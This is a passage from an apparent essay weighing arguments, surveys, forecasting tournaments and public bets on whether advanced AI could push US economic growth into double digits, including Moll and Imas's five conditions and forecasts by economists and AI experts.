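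The exercise helps guard against underestimating compound growth. It is less useful for judging the argument about AI, because people's sense of a plausible income comes from an economy where labor was always scarce. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that growth sped up after the Neolithic and industrial revolutions, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Those countries could copy others' technology, so they are an imperfect precedent for the United States, but they show that people can build factories and train workers quickly enough for such growth.

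### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, buyers and investors for the extra output, no cyber incidents that destroy much of that output's value, and automated research that leads to explosive technological progress.

The speed of automation affects when growth would accelerate, not whether it eventually could. Even Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, expects AI to spread more slowly than most people assume (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). According to business spending data from the payments company Ramp, the share of businesses that pay for AI rose only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1 percent. That share doesn't measure how much work those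 businesses give to AI.

The best reply is that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to reorganize work around them, while a firm could add a capable AI system much as it hires a person. Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers. The comparison does seem to fit only AI that can do whole jobs, because a firm that automates half of a job still has to reorganize the other half.

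Continued spending on automated goods matters more in the long run. People may prefer human services, some jobs may be too messy to automate fully, and some physical inputs may stay scarce. These affect GDP growth because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If automated products receive half of all spending and their output grows by 20 percent a year while other output stays constant, GDP grows by about 10 percent a year. If they receive a fifth of spending, GDP grows by 4 percent.

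But investment also counts as spending. If a quarter of spending went to new machines and production of those machines grew by 20 percent a year, GDP would grow by 5 percent even if consumption didn't grow. Capital could then accumulate without diminishing returns while GDP grew no faster than Moll and Imas expect. People might not keep investing that much, though, since the machines would make little that consumers wanted more of.

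*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes an older argument by the writer Martin Ford that full automation would eventually make a mass-market economy decline because workers are also its customers. But income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it or buy more machines. Demand falls short when owners want to save more than firms want to invest. Governments and central banks can respond with transfers or lower interest rates, so a shortfall seems more likely to cause recessions than to limit growth permanently. A lasting collapse in investment would be more serious, because the long-run argument depends on people continuing to build machines.

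The model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out the fall in demand that lost wages would cause, so its extreme scenario assumes that somebody still buys the output.

AI companies, at least, are investing as if they expect buyers. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates the growth that would justify this investment. According to the summary in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, if the companies are investing rationally, productivity in the AI sector will rise by about 170 percent and GDP in 2030 will be 5 to 58 percentage points higher, or roughly 1 to 12 points of extra growth a year over four years. The brief considers the low end the most useful for decisions because the higher figures assume further productivity booms. Even the low figure depends on strong assumptions about market power and the probability of a boom. Heavy investment by AI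 companies is therefore compatible with single-digit growth.

Cyberattacks could do great damage without ending growth. In *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues* (Krugman 2026), the technology writer Azeem Azhar explains that AI models can now find many software vulnerabilities quickly and combine them in new ways. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* adds that when tasks are complements, damage to a single weak link, such as the financial system, can be very costly.

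The long-run effect depends on how often such attacks happen. In an AK economy that grows by 20 percent a year, an attack that destroyed a tenth of the capital stock would set output back by about seven months. Attacks that destroyed 5 percent of the capital stock every year would act like extra wear and permanently lower growth by 5 percentage points. In the earlier example, where machine productivity is 0.3 and growth is 2.5 percent, this would be enough to stop growth. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair vulnerabilities, but nobody knows whether they will keep up.

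The condition about automated research is stricter than fast growth requires. Once machines can do all work, a constant machine productivity of 0.6 is enough for 10 percent growth, given the earlier rates of 25 percent for saving and 5 percent for depreciation. Moll and Imas have a stronger case for the next 15 years, though, because someone still has to invent machines that can do all work that productively.

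Fast growth depends on several related conditions, and treating them as independent can make it seem less likely than it is. For example, AI that could automate research would probably also make it easier to automate other work. If five conditions each had a 60 percent chance, all five would hold only 8 percent of the time if they were independent, but more often if meeting one made the others more likely.

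Nolan reports Moll's explanation that insiders expect so much more because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to the whole economy. Moll thinks German industry insiders made the same mistake during the gas crisis of 2022. This is plausible, but economists may also extrapolate too readily from 150 years of steady growth.

### What surveys find

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" whose past forecasts had been unusually accurate, and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 came from industry and 25 from policy organizations.

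Participants forecast US growth twice, first based on everything they believed and then assuming that AI advances rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and do them at least as cheaply and reliably. The scenario specifies only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how widely firms would use it.

| Group | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if AI advances rapidly | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2050 if AI advances rapidly |
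|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

*Median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth, averaged over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, from Karger and colleagues.*

Moll and Imas are more optimistic about growth than the median economist, even when that economist assumes rapid progress in AI. The median AI expert's forecast is also far from Amodei's 10 to 15 percent, perhaps partly because people with striking expectations are more likely to publish them. The gap between AI insiders and economists is much wider in the published forecasts collected in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) than in the survey. The survey has its own selection problem, since the researchers invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. Reweighting the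 economists' answers to match the invited group by experience and region made little difference.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. They most often said that even very capable AI would raise growth so little because adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars. According to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Respondents who expected the fastest growth tended to think scientific breakthroughs would outweigh such obstacles.

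Slow adoption explains the economists' forecast for 2030 better than the one for 2050. By the late 2040s, firms would have had more than 15 years to adopt machines that already matched people on cost. The forecast of 3.5 percent could still be consistent with the theory, because in the earlier example with machine workers, machines just cheap enough to replace people are still too expensive to sustain growth. The economists were also very unsure, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

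Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues find instead that most of the disagreement about the long run is over how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Better measurements of AI's abilities may therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace or assist workers, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. The survey did not ask for a growth forecast, so they entered the median answers into their model. In the result, GDP in 2030 is about 8 percent above its level without AI, close to their "substantial" scenario, and cognitive employment falls by 4 percent.

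That adds roughly 2 points a year to growth, while the public in the other survey expected total growth of only 2.4 percent. The samples differ, but the contrast suggests that people may accept premises that imply faster growth than they would forecast directly. The contrast could equally mean that the model leaves out obstacles people have in mind.

### Tournaments and bets

*Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament meant to bring the two camps together. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. They read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people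 spent 20 to 80 hours each on their opponents' arguments, and their forecasts still didn't converge. The article concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to overcome beliefs formed from a lifetime of other evidence.

Short-term forecasts can be checked soon. Elon Musk guessed in September 2026 that AI would roughly double US growth to about 4 percent in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Even if he is right, the growth might come from building data centers rather than from machines replacing workers.

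Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 on slower growth, against $60,000 staked on fast growth by the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The terms use the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Imas is not a party to the bet.

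At these odds, betting on fast growth pays on average if its probability is above 20 percent, so MacAskill's side could take the bet without thinking fast growth likely. The odds are also an imperfect measure of belief, because winnings may matter less to people in an economy that has just become much richer. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043.

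Moll's bet does not distinguish between a wide range of outcomes. Moll would win even if US income per person grew by 12 percent a year from 2030 to 2033, which would make Amodei's forecast look right and the baseline of 4 to 5 percent look far too low.
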